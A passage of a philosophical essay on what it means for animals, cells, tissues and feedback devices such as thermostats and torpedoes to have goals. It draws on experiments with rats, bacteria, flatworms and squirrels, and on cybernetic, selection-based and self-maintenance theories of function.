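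The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks had reached the food on about 30 per cent of trials, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied by citing a pigeon that pecked at a light because the light had always come before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. As the pecking died away, food again followed the light, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in forty trials. The pecking returned after the bird had been fed without pecking, which is hard to explain if the bird believed that pecking got it fed. This is a good reply about pigeons, but it applies to the chicks only if their lapses had the same cause.

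Hershberger thought that a chick selects something to see closer up and that its legs then work automatically to bring this about, through a feedback loop. Reversing the feedback makes the loop produce the opposite result. On his reading, the chick has something like a set point, a close view of the cup, and lacks only the knowledge of how its steps affect that view. Its failure is therefore evidence that it lacks a belief about what its action does, but leaves room for a goal in the weakest of the four senses.

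### Paths that a rat has not yet taken

Tests that record brain activity come closer to detecting what people ordinarily mean by imagining. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Once researchers know where each cell fires, they can work out from the cells' activity alone which place it corresponds to.

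Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster used this method in *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (2013). Their rats looked for liquid chocolate in an open arena two metres square, with 36 small wells in the floor. On a given day, one well was "home" and repeatedly held chocolate. Between visits to it, the rats had to search for chocolate in another well. While a rat paused, its place cells sometimes fired in a sequence that traced a path from the animal's location within a fraction of a second. Before the rat went home, these paths tended to lead to the home well and predicted the route it then took, even when the rat had not made that particular journey before.

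The rat's brain therefore represented places where the rat was not, in an order it had not yet followed. This is more than a stored description of the target, and it would count as simulation if simulating one route were enough. But the kind of simulation that matters for Joan's choice between the plane and the train also involves comparing several outcomes. A sequence that leads home represents one route, and is not evidence that the rat compared it with another.

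It is also uncertain what the sequences do for the rat. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded them but did not disrupt them, so the rats might have gone home just as well without them. The sequences also do not always lead where the animal wants to go. Alyssa Carey, Youki Tanaka and Matthijs van der Meer gave rats a maze with food on one side and water on the other, and made them hungry or thirsty on different days. Their 2019 paper, *Reward revaluation biases hippocampal replay content away from the preferred outcome*, reports that the sequences favoured the side the rats wanted less. If the sequences were simply the rat picturing what it was about to fetch, they would be expected to favour the side it wanted more. They may instead help the rat keep track of options it is neglecting, or store memories of the maze. The recordings also do not establish that a rat consciously pictures the home well,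 because a rat that pictured nothing could produce the same ones.

### A bacterium with no map

A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* finds food without anything like place cells. It swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles briefly, then sets off in a nearly random direction. When the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, it delays the next tumble. Runs toward the source therefore last longer than runs away from it, and over many runs the cell drifts toward it.

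To swim up a chemical gradient, a bacterium must compare concentrations, but it is too small to easily compare them at its two ends. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly moved swimming bacteria into a solution with more attractant, spread evenly. Although there was no gradient to follow, the cells swam smoothly for a while, as if they were heading up one. They were evidently comparing the present with the recent past. Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg estimated in 1986 that *E. coli* compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it. Small chemical changes to the cell's receptors serve as the memory.

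This memory concerns where the cell has been and represents neither the food nor its location. The cell also doesn't seem to store a set point, or preferred amount, for food, because its tumbling returns to about the usual rate in any steady concentration, high or low. One could say that it has a set point for its own signalling, which rising concentrations disturb, but that goal would concern tumbling rather than food.

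In the 1960s, Julius Adler ran something like a devaluation test on bacteria. He showed that *E. coli* mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swim toward it. The comparison is imperfect because the mutants never had a chance to learn that galactose was useless to them. *E. coli*'s response to oxygen, however, does depend partly on the cell's own energy supply. If the bacterium's goal is to survive, something other than a representation of survival must make that its goal.

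### Worms with two heads

Michael Levin and Dennett credit single cells with goals, and Levin thinks that tissues have larger ones. In *Intrinsic motivation in evolved, engineered, and hybrid systems*, a talk to roboticists, he says that a single cell cares only about such things as acidity and hunger, over a few minutes and a tiny region, while a group of cells can aim at building a limb. His examples are bodies that reach their normal form after being damaged or rearranged. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows an amputated leg and stops when the leg is complete. When Levin's group scrambled the faces of tadpoles, putting the eyes on the back of the head and the mouth off to one side, the organs moved along unusual paths until the animals were normal frogs. He describes the finished anatomy as a set point, and adds that no individual cell knows what a finger is.

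Levin uses "goal" broadly. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) treat a goal as an outcome that an agent promotes, which in the simplest cases takes only persistence and plasticity. On this account, a home thermostat is an agent. They say explicitly that cells are not goal-directed in the way that people are. So the claim that tissue has goals need not imply that anything in it represents the outcome, although Levin often argues that something does.

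Levin's best case for a stored outcome is the planarian, a flatworm that regrows a whole body from a piece. Normally a head grows at the front cut and a tail at the rear one. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy* (2017), Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues cut pieces from the middle of worms and kept them for three days in octanol, which closes channels that carry electrical signals between neighbouring cells. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end, and most of the others grew into normal-looking worms. When the researchers later cut these normal-looking worms in plain water, about a quarter of the pieces again grew two heads.

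So the change in these worms did not show until someone cut them. The team found no difference from ordinary worms in the tissues, the distribution of stem cells or the activity of the main genes that mark the front and back of the body. The pattern of voltage across the cells' membranes did differ, and the team concluded that this pattern stores the altered body plan.

The stored state is arguably a represented goal. The worm has one head, but the state relates to a two-headed body that does not yet exist and may never. Like the cat's mental representation of a mouse, the state can be present when its object is absent. The researchers could also change it without changing the worm's genes, much as one can turn up a thermostat without rewiring it.

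But a state can cause a worm to grow two heads without representing a two-headed body. Suppose that a local signal determines whether each wound becomes a head or a tail, and that octanol leaves the signal at the rear wound unsettled. Some pieces would then grow a second head even though no part of the worm contained a plan of the whole body. The proportions fit this explanation quite well, because one would expect a stored description of a two-headed body to produce two heads more than a quarter of the time. The state also differs from a thermostat's setting, which triggers a correction at once. A worm "set" to two heads should start growing the second one, but it keeps one head until someone cuts it.

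The flatworm experiment is good evidence that something lasting and changeable influences later growth, and weaker evidence that it is a description of the body to be grown. The axolotl's leg is the better candidate for a set point, because growth stops when the leg is whole. Neither case gives any sign that tissue compares possible bodies before building one.

### What a failed test leaves open

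Failing one of these tests does not prove that an animal has no represented goal. Heyes and Dickinson say that if behaviour doesn't change, either the action was not based on a belief and a desire or the experimenter altered the wrong thing. In their example, rats switched from hunger to thirst change how fast they work for sugar water, but only if they have already tasted both the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who left out the tasting would probably conclude, wrongly, that the rats were working out of habit.

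Illness can raise the same difficulty. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, taught sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, with half the rats learning them the other way round. The sequence earned sugar water in a single session. Half the rats then got the injection at once. The rest got it six hours later, when the illness no longer spoils the taste. The next day, with no sugar on offer, the rats in the first group did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats cut down on the first action as well if they had tasted the sugar again after being ill. It seems that a rat can have an aversion without yet knowing about it, and has to taste the food to find out. (Robert Rescorla did find an effect without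 any re-tasting, in a different apparatus.)

The second action, which came just before the sugar, declined even though the animals had not re-tasted it. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to a simpler process, in which the food's value directly strengthens or weakens whatever an animal does close to it. So behaviour can depend on the food's value even if the animal has no idea what its action produces, which is a good reason for Heyes and Dickinson to insist on both conditions.

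A rat may also represent an outcome without acting on it. The amphetamine-treated rats that kept pressing for spoiled food visited the food tray less than rats whose food was still good. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* reports the same pattern in mice. After long training, the mice kept pressing the lever when the food lost value, but they licked less and checked for food less often. These animals had not forgotten what the food was like, even though its value did not affect their pressing.

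Heyes and Dickinson warn that if people can explain away every failed test and still claim that the animal has beliefs, nothing will stop them from saying that sunflowers want to face the light. They want defenders of animal minds to say in advance which results would change their view.

Suppose someone made an experienced squirrel ill with hazelnuts. If she went on burying them in October, she might be following an instinct, or she might not have tasted one since the illness. If she stopped, that would suggest she buries nuts because she values them as food. It would not show that she expects winter, because a squirrel that never thinks beyond the next meal could also refuse to bury something that disgusts her.

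## Goals as states restored by feedback

On one view, a goal in an animal or a machine requires only that something measures how far the present state is from a certain end state, and that the measurement drives behaviour that reduces the difference. Because the difference exists now, it can cause behaviour in the ordinary way, and nothing has to imagine the end state. A heating system, for example, can keep a house warm through winter without expecting winter, because it responds to how cold the house is now.

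In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the idea to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They then wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The paper distinguishes machines that have purposes of their own from those that only serve the purposes of their users. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock does not move toward any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can just as well fire it at random, so nothing in the gun itself makes it hit the target. By contrast, the paper calls a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful".

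The torpedo, unlike the gun, uses negative feedback. Its distance from the goal at each moment produces a signal that reduces the distance. Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to a signal without correcting anything. The paper applies the same idea to people. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses the purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that chases a moving light may fail in the same way if each overshoot produces a stronger signal to turn back, which makes it overshoot by more. Feedback can therefore make a system miss its goal, which is a problem for anyone who wants to identify a system's goals by what it succeeds in reaching.

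Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow contrasted an amoeba, which merely follows whatever it is reacting to, with a cat that runs toward the place where a mouse is about to be. They counted both as purposeful, so on their view an animal can have a goal without foresight, though foresight makes its pursuit more effective.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is unclear about whether purpose requires feedback. It classes a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful but without feedback, because the strike is too fast for the snake's eyes to correct. Yet it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because the animal needs "signals from the goal" at some time. The snake presumably gets them before it strikes. Critics objected that a missing mouse sends no signals to a cat. The phrase doesn't suit a thermostat either, because a temperature that the room has not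 reached sends no signals. The thermostat receives a signal from the actual temperature and needs something else to compare it with.

### A heated room

Suppose that a heater works harder the further a room falls below 20 degrees. (Many household thermostats only switch the heating on and off, but this version is easier to calculate.) The temperature T then changes at the rate

dT/dt = −a(T − Tout) + k(T* − T)

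The first term is the heat that leaks out, which grows with the difference between the room temperature, T, and the outside temperature, Tout. The second is the heat the heater adds. The sensor is a thermometer that measures T, the set point T* is a stored value of 20, and a controller compares the two by subtraction. Gas provides the power, and the burner's heat is the action.

Let a be 0.1 and k be 0.9, with time in hours. The room settles where the two terms cancel:

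T = (aTout + kT*) / (a + k) = 0.1Tout + 18

With feedback control, the room settles at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 17 when it is −10. If the heater instead burned at a fixed rate, just enough to hold the room at 18 when it is 0 outside, the room would fall to 8 degrees when the outside temperature dropped to −10. A room with no heater would also fall by the full 10 degrees, from 0 to −10. Feedback control therefore reduces the effect of a 10-degree drop outside to a 1-degree drop inside.

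The starting temperature hardly matters. With 0 degrees outside, a room that starts at 5 degrees and a room that starts at 15 are both within a degree of 18 after three hours. But neither reaches 20. If the room did reach 20, the heater would shut off and the room would cool, so some error has to remain to keep the heater running. (A controller that also adds up past errors can close the gap.)

### Persistence and plasticity

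After the war, several philosophers tried to describe what the torpedo, the thermostat and the hunting animal have in common without referring to their machinery. They settled on two features of behaviour, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it adjusts to disturbances to stay on course, at least within a certain range. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives the example of a falcon that heads for its prey from wherever it starts in a field and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something blocks the way.

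Ernest Nagel made this more exact in 1961. He called a system "directively organised" toward a state G if, when a change in one part would otherwise take the system out of G, its other parts change in ways that keep it in G or bring it back. His favourite example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks, its kidneys take more water out of the blood and its muscles release less into it. The definition does not refer to the future or to anyone's intentions. It also allows for degrees, because some systems can compensate for more changes than others, as when a small boiler might keep a house warm in a frost but not in a blizzard.

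McShea explains both features by a larger field that surrounds and directs whatever has the goal, as a ship's sound surrounds and directs a torpedo. He suggests that a human want may be a mental field of this kind. The thing directed also needs some freedom to wander, or it would make no errors to correct. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, connect this freedom with the possibility of failure. Squirrels eat most acorns, and a lion usually fails to catch the gazelle. If every acorn became an oak, they argue, it would be pointless to say that acorns aim at anything.

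### The ball in the bowl

A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and rolls back if nudged. A pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind swings for a while, then comes to rest where it hung before. Both are plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*.

One response is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only slightly. Nagel's organisation comes in degrees, and the marble copes with few disturbances and only inside the bowl. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, were willing to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed. Nagel would not go this far, because he thought the term would no longer distinguish anything if nearly every process qualified. So he and others looked for a further condition.

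Nagel required that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent. A pendulum fails this condition because the laws of mechanics determine how strongly gravity pulls it back when someone pushes it aside. A steam engine with a Watt governor meets it. As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls on hinged arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve. But if someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms, because no law of nature links the two.

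This condition is hard to state without either admitting pendulums or excluding real goal-directed systems. Bedau first reads it as requiring any two independent variables. A pendulum on a rubber band then passes, because gravity and the temperature of the rubber both affect how it swings. If the condition requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet under it passes. If the two forces must also work in coordination, the kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds separately to the water in the blood. If the restoring force must be independent of the disturbance, most real goal-directed systems fail, because they work by making the restoring force depend on the disturbance. Nagel eventually made an exception for dependence that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that a bowl brings about the return of a marble inside it in the same sense,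 because the marble no longer rolls back if someone shatters the bowl.

Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn propose a different condition in the Principia Cybernetica Web article. They write that a stable system returns to its equilibrium without effort, whereas a goal-directed system must actively intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. This condition excludes the marble and includes the heated room, which would cool to the outside temperature if the gas ran out. But it also seems to include a table-tennis ball floating above an upturned hair dryer. Keeping the ball up takes power, and the ball returns if someone nudges it, yet nothing measures its position.

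The hair dryer suggests a third condition, that a separate signal must control the energy. The 1943 paper comes close to this when it defines active behaviour as behaviour in which "the input does not energize the output directly". *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, looking back on the origins of cybernetics, puts the point more strongly, stating that information went around the circuit and that considerations of energy were "immaterial". In the heated room, a weak signal from the thermometer controls a burner that gets its heat from gas.

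This condition distinguishes between systems that obey the same equation. For example, the air in a cellar cut into rock at a constant 20 degrees gains heat from the rock in proportion to the difference in temperature, and loses heat to the outside in the same way. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the cellar obeys the same equation as the heated room. It settles at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 17 when it is −10. The cellar supports the observation by Thalos (2009), in *Systems*, that equilibrium, attractor and gain (how strongly a system responds) do not obviously belong to any particular kind of thing.

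The heated room differs from the cellar in that someone could cut the wire from its thermometer. The burner, the gas and the room would all remain, but the heat would no longer depend on the temperature. The cellar has no such wire, because the difference in temperature itself drives the flow of heat. A glacier presumably has none either. This also helps answer Bedau's point about the bowl. Shattering the bowl removes the thing that pushes the marble back, whereas disconnecting the governor leaves the engine and its steam as they were and only stops the speed from controlling the steam.

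The separate signal is probably the best of the three repairs, but it implies that some simple devices have goals. *The Things We Do* uses the flush toilet as its first example of feedback control. As the water in the tank drops, a float sinks and opens a valve, and the pressure in the pipes refills the tank. If a separate signal is enough for a goal, then the toilet has the goal of a full tank.

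### Whether a goal must do some good

Bedau thinks no condition of this kind can work, because value is missing from the marble's behavior. A woodpecker benefits from finding the grubs it hunts, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble can roll to the bottom of a bowl without benefiting anything.

To show that complexity is no substitute for value, he imagines an absurd pendulum. It hangs from a balloon on a rubber band over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the band's length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. However many parts he adds, it seems no more goal-directed than a plain pendulum. He then adds a benefit to the marble and bowl. He imagines an animal that has a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, and people who use a marble and bowl to test whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble has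 a function and belongs to a goal-directed system, although it rolls exactly as before.

Bedau uses "benefit" to mean something that is good for a thing with interests of its own. Water benefits a plant in this sense, but not the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool also needs water to continue.

A defender of feedback can reply that nothing in the absurd pendulum is under control, complicated as it is. No part of it measures the bob's position and adjusts the magnet in response, so the separate-signal condition already excludes it. Bedau could add a camera that watches the bob and a circuit that switches the magnet in response. The pendulum would then be a real feedback device that benefits nobody, and intuitions about whether it has a goal are likely to differ. The defender can say that it has a pointless goal, just as a person does who tries to step on every third paving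 stone.

The balance organ example is weak evidence for a similar reason. Once the marble is inside the animal, the animal uses the marble's position to determine which way to lean, so the marble has become the sensor in a larger feedback system. The example adds the benefit and the feedback at the same time, so it can't show which of them matters. Bedau expects a reply like this and answers that a solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without either of them having a goal. But a solar system, unlike the animal, doesn't use its parts to correct anything.

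Weapons are the hardest case for Bedau, who explains goals by who benefits. Suppose that a homing torpedo is still adrift years after its war has ended. It turns toward a passing ferry and follows when the ferry changes course. Hitting the ferry would benefit nobody, yet it would be odd to deny that this is the torpedo's goal. Bedau might answer that the torpedo inherits its goal from the people who once stood to benefit. But as Tugby mentions, Rosenblueth and Wiener noted in 1950 that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent victims whom its designer never meant to harm, and it is hard to see whose benefit would explain that goal.

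Benefit still seems relevant to whose goal it is and why it matters if the system fails. But the torpedo example makes it doubtful that having a goal requires a benefit.

### Which end state is the goal

When it is freezing outside, the heated room never reaches 20 degrees and always returns to about 18. Its goal is 18 if we define the goal as the state the room returns to after disturbances, but 20 if we define it as the state the controller compares with the thermometer reading.

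The difference is clearer if the thermometer is faulty and reads 5 degrees too low. The heater then works as if the set point were 25, and when it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 22.5. If we went by behaviour alone, we would have to say that the system now has a different goal and is doing as well as before. Bedau makes this objection to treating every equilibrium as a goal, since a faulty system would then be directed at the wrong state. It seems better to say that the system still has the goal of 20 degrees and is failing to reach it, but only the stored value supports this description.

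Heating that keeps a room warm also keeps the pipes unfrozen, the butter soft and the thermometer warm, and it restores all of these states after a cold night. One way to find out which one the system controls is to separate them, as Wright's experimenter could with lamps and plankton. If someone holds a candle under the thermometer, the heating goes off and the room gets cold while the thermometer stays warm. So the system controls the temperature at the thermometer.

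Taken strictly, this method gives an odd result for a torpedo that steers by comparing the sound at two microphones. An experimenter with a loudspeaker could lead it away from any ship, so its goal would be equal loudness at the microphones. One can accept this, or say the goal is the ship because the builders designed the torpedo to find ships. The second answer is more natural, but it makes the goal depend on design, and the feedback theory was supposed to explain goals without design.

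Animals raise the same difficulty. The philosopher Douglas Ehring imagined a bird of prey that consistently misses its aim and usually only wounds its victims. Its behaviour is persistent and plastic with respect to wounding, although its goal is to kill. Scheffler's waiting cat would also go after a bowl of cream, so we cannot simply equate its goal with whatever it would pursue.

Defenders can specify the conditions more carefully by defining the goal as whatever the behaviour would lead to if no obstacle got in the way. Tugby thinks this is hard to do without circularity. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the claim is only that the outcome would happen unless something stopped it, which is true of every outcome. He suggests that being directed at a goal may be a real property of some systems, which explains what they would do but does not reduce to it.

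### Whether a set point is a representation

Another way to decide which state is a system's goal is to say that something inside the system represents it. The philosopher Fred Adams proposed this for feedback systems in general in 1979, and said that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature. Tugby finds it hard to see how such simple systems could literally contain representations.

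A separately stored set point seems to qualify, but only barely. It stays at 20 degrees even though the room never reaches that temperature, and it guides the heater, since when it is 0 degrees outside, raising the set point to 22 would warm the room from 18 degrees to 19.8. It also lets us meaningfully say that the system has failed, as in the case of the faulty thermometer.

The main doubt is about what the stored value stands for. With the faulty thermometer, the heater stops only when the room is actually at 25 degrees. We say that the set point stands for 20 because the makers marked the dial that way and meant the thermometer to be accurate. If the same device had come together by chance, with no marks on it, there might be no fact about whether it was aiming at 20 and failing or aiming at 25. So even this simple representation seems to get its exact meaning from what somebody designed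 it to do, or from some other source of function.

Some feedback systems have no part that stores the state they maintain. In a Watt governor, the speed that the engine is supposed to keep depends on the weight of the balls, the length of the arms and the way they connect to the valve. Likewise, the level in a toilet tank depends on the float and its arm. Calling the arm a representation of a full tank would add little to saying that the tank fills to a certain height.

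The third line of the argument that goals must be imagined is that something present must stand for the goal state. This holds for a thermostat with a stored value, although the thermostat has no model of what the heating will do. (Theorems about regulators may imply that harder tasks require such a model.) The governor is a more serious problem for the argument. If it has the goal of keeping the engine at a certain speed, the third line is false, because nothing in the governor stands for that speed. A defender of the argument can deny that the governor has a goal, but not on the basis of its behavior, which is as persistent and plastic as the thermostat's. *E. coli* is more like the governor in this respect, since it seems to store no preferred amount of food.

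## Innate goals from natural selection and self-maintenance

Nobody built *E. coli* or set it to look for food, and nothing in it seems to describe the food it swims toward. If finding food is one of its goals, the goal must come from something else. Some philosophers trace it to the bacterium's ancestors, which left more descendants because they swam this way. Others trace it to the bacterium's present need to rebuild itself from what it finds, because it is always breaking down. Either explanation would also allow a young squirrel to have goals in her first autumn, though which goals she has sometimes depends on the explanation.

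### What burying nuts is for

Wright, who used plankton to separate goals from functions, proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later tied this kind of explanation to natural selection. On their account, a trait's function is whatever it did in earlier generations that led selection to favour it.

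Suppose some early squirrels inherited a tendency to bury some of the nuts they found in autumn, while others ate what they could and left the rest. The buriers survived more winters, and their young inherited the tendency. Eventually nearly every squirrel buried nuts, in large part because doing so had supplied food in winter. So burying nuts is for having food in winter. Forgotten acorns also sprout, but burying nuts is for planting oaks only if the extra oaks also helped buriers leave more young than their neighbours did.

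Past winters explain why a squirrel digs this October, so no future state has to cause the digging. Mayr also used his genetic program to avoid causes in the future, but the selection account doesn't require the genes to describe the outcome. It also explains how a trait can have a function it fails to perform. If a squirrel dies in November before eating her nuts, her digging was still for winter food, and a diseased heart that hardly pumps is still for pumping, because these functions depend on what happened in earlier generations.

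But selection can also act on things that are not alive, such as clay, which is Bedau's example. Crystals of some clays copy their flaws as they grow, and pieces that break off seed new crystals. If a certain flaw made the clay spread faster along streams, the flaw would become common because of that effect, and on the selection account, spreading the clay would be what the flaw is for. Bedau thinks this is the wrong result, because spreading does the clay no good. A defender of the selection account can accept the result and say that "for" only marks a type of explanation. But then it is doubtful that being for something is enough to give anything a goal.

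### What the squirrel is after

A squirrel in a garden where the owner fills a feeder all year may never need the nuts she buries. Her burying is still for winter food on the selection account, but it is less clear that she herself is after winter food. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt reared young squirrels alone, on a liquid diet and without any earth to dig in. When he gave them nuts, they scratched at the bare floor, pushed the nut down with their snouts and made covering movements with their paws. These squirrels seem to have been after something much more immediate than food for the winter.

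Biologists disagree about which of these outcomes to call the goal. The theoretical biologist James DiFrisco, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), identifies a behaviour's goal with the aspect of fitness it serves, so the squirrel's goal would be something like surviving the winter. The essay's own example suggests that goals can be more specific. A hare that runs from a fox is trying to escape that fox, a goal it did not have before the fox appeared. Selection may have made hares cautious in general, but it did not determine whether this one should dart left or right.

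Catching prey and producing offspring could both be called goals, on different timescales. Bourrat and Barron (2026) note in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that either describes a cheetah's goal equally well. Similarly, a squirrel's goal could be to hide a nut this minute, to eat in January, and to leave young over her lifetime.

This helps with the vocabulary, but hiding the nut and eating in January can still be separate goals. Suppose a jay empties every hole as soon as the squirrel leaves. If the squirrel keeps burying nuts at the same rate, her behaviour is persistent with respect to getting nuts underground, since she digs elsewhere when she hits a root, but not with respect to having food in winter. Real squirrels are probably somewhere in between. The fox squirrels that spent longer covering nuts when others were present seem to respond to the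 risk of theft, which matters for winter food but hardly for getting a nut underground.

Neander noticed that a trait usually has a chain of effects, each of which helped selection to favour it. In her example, a change in an antelope's haemoglobin lets its blood take up more oxygen, which lets it live on higher ground, which helps it to survive and reproduce. She argued that the function most specific to the trait is the first effect in the chain, taking up oxygen. On this view, the squirrel's paw movements are most specifically for covering the nut, which is fairly close to what the squirrel seems to be after.

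So function and goal sometimes differ only slightly, but selection does not guarantee this, and they differ more in Wright's plankton. Selection can explain how the squirrel came to have an innate goal, but identifying that goal still requires looking at what her behaviour now adjusts to.

### A squirrel made by lightning

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranging its matter into an exact copy of him. The lightning could also produce a copy of a squirrel. This squirrel would have no ancestors and would never have seen a nut, but she would have the same nerves and muscles as an ordinary squirrel, so she would bury nuts in autumn and dig some of them up in January.

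On the selection account, none of this has a purpose. Selection never favoured her burying nuts, because no ancestor of hers ever did so, and for the same reason her heart is not for pumping blood. Most people find this hard to believe. A vet who examined her would say that her heart was working properly, and would not have to take that back after hearing about the lightning.

Millikan accepts the consequence. In 1984 she held that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions. Defenders of her view note that biologists classify by descent, so a thing without ancestors is strictly not a squirrel, however much it looks like one. They also say that the theory is about what functions are in the actual world, where nothing as complicated as a squirrel forms by chance, so people's reactions to such an impossible animal are poor evidence against the theory.

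This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of function, but it is less convincing for goals, partly because a milder version of the case must have happened many times. The first squirrel that tended to bury nuts had no ancestors that selection had favoured for doing so. On the selection account, she therefore did not bury nuts for winter food, even though doing so may have kept her alive. The account implies that her great-grandchildren did bury them for winter food, although they dug in the same way and survived for the same reason. We can describe the history in these terms, but it would be odd to say that the family acquired a goal when nothing about any individual had changed.

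Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, reports a further criticism, that selection presupposes the purposeful activity it is supposed to explain, because it only works on organisms that already keep themselves alive and reproduce. That would be circular only if keeping oneself alive is already a purposeful activity, which defenders of selection need not grant. But the criticism does raise the possibility that the squirrel's goals come from how she is organised now. If they do, the copy in the swamp has them too, from the first second.

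### How a cell keeps itself going

In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined life by self-production, which they called "autopoiesis". *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) starts from the related idea that an organism's activity helps create the conditions the organism needs to exist. Its parts therefore exist partly because of what they do, as in Wright's formula, but within one lifetime. Mossio and Bich take the organism's goal to be maintaining these conditions.

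To see how this works in *E. coli*, we need the idea of a constraint, which Bich uses to mean a structure that channels a process and stays the same while the process lasts. A pipe constrains the flow of water. An enzyme constrains a chemical reaction, because the reaction would hardly happen without it and the enzyme comes out unchanged.

People made the pipes in a house, but *E. coli* makes its own enzymes. Take one that helps to break down sugar. The cell's ribosomes, which assemble proteins, built it. Ribosomes need energy, and some of that energy comes from the sugar that the enzyme helps to break down. The enzyme and the ribosomes would both drift off into the water without a membrane around them, and the membrane consists largely of fats that other enzymes make. The ribosomes built those enzymes as well. If one follows any of these dependencies far enough, it leads back to where it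 started. This is closure, which Montévil and Mossio (2015) describe as a mutual dependence in which constraints rely on one another and also help to maintain one another. (The cell isn't closed in the sense of being sealed. Sugar goes in and waste comes out all the time.)

These parts do not last. Proteins lose their shape and membranes leak, so a cell that stopped rebuilding itself would soon fall apart, while a stone in the same puddle can do nothing for a century and still be a stone. Writers in this tradition call the cell's condition precarious. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility within it, and illustrate them with a "glider", a small pattern that travels across the grid of a simple computer simulation called the Game of Life. A cell seems to be fragile in all these ways. It can burst as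 a whole, any process in it stops when the others no longer supply it, and everything in it runs down without fuel. (Laboratories do keep *E. coli* in freezers for decades and then revive it, so a cell has to be active for its parts to need constant replacement.)

Closure and precariousness together are supposed to explain why some things are good or bad for the cell. Sugar is good for the cell because the processes that make it up would stop without sugar, and a chemical that punctures the membrane is bad because it would stop those processes. The function of each part then follows from what the rest of the organism needs. Barandiaran and Rama explain that, on this view, the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and veins depend on its doing so, and that it should pump at the rate they require at the moment. This account applies equally to the squirrel from the swamp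 and to any other squirrel.

Barrett points out that Varela's original theory makes no difference in value among the states in which a system remains viable. A cell about to starve would be doing as well as one with plenty of sugar. To address this, Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity in 2005. An adaptive system detects that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and responds before it reaches them.

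*E. coli* prefers glucose, and it makes the enzymes for digesting lactose in quantity only when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. When there is no lactose, a protein binds to the DNA and blocks the genes for these enzymes. Bich calls such parts regulatory constraints, because they act on other constraints in response to conditions inside or outside the cell. He argues that closure gives an organism a goal, but that the organism needs regulation to pursue it, by changing what it does as circumstances require.

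A thermostat regulates too. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that the devices of cybernetics serve a purpose without having one, and Bich builds on this distinction. The protein that blocks the lactose genes saves the cell from wasting material on useless enzymes, and the cell that benefits is what makes the protein. But warming a room does nothing to build or repair the thermostat. (Whether any machine could meet these conditions is a separate question.)

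### Flames, whirlpools and a pair of chemicals

A candle flame also helps keep itself going. Its heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick, turns to vapour and burns, and the hot gas rises and pulls in fresh air. If a light draught bends the flame, the flame straightens again. Whirlpools maintain their shape too. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, mentions the vortex as the usual example of a form that arises entirely from how its parts interact. If keeping itself going is enough for something to have a goal, then flames and whirlpools seem to have goals.

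Mossio and Bich call such cases controversial, although they think closure is very unlikely to occur outside biology. Bich later argued for excluding whirlpools and similar patterns because they depend entirely on outside conditions, involve at most one constraint, and are effects of the moving water that do nothing themselves. The first reason is weak, because *E. coli* does not make the sugar it lives on, just as a flame does not make its candle. The last is doubtful for flames, because their heat melts the next bit of wax.

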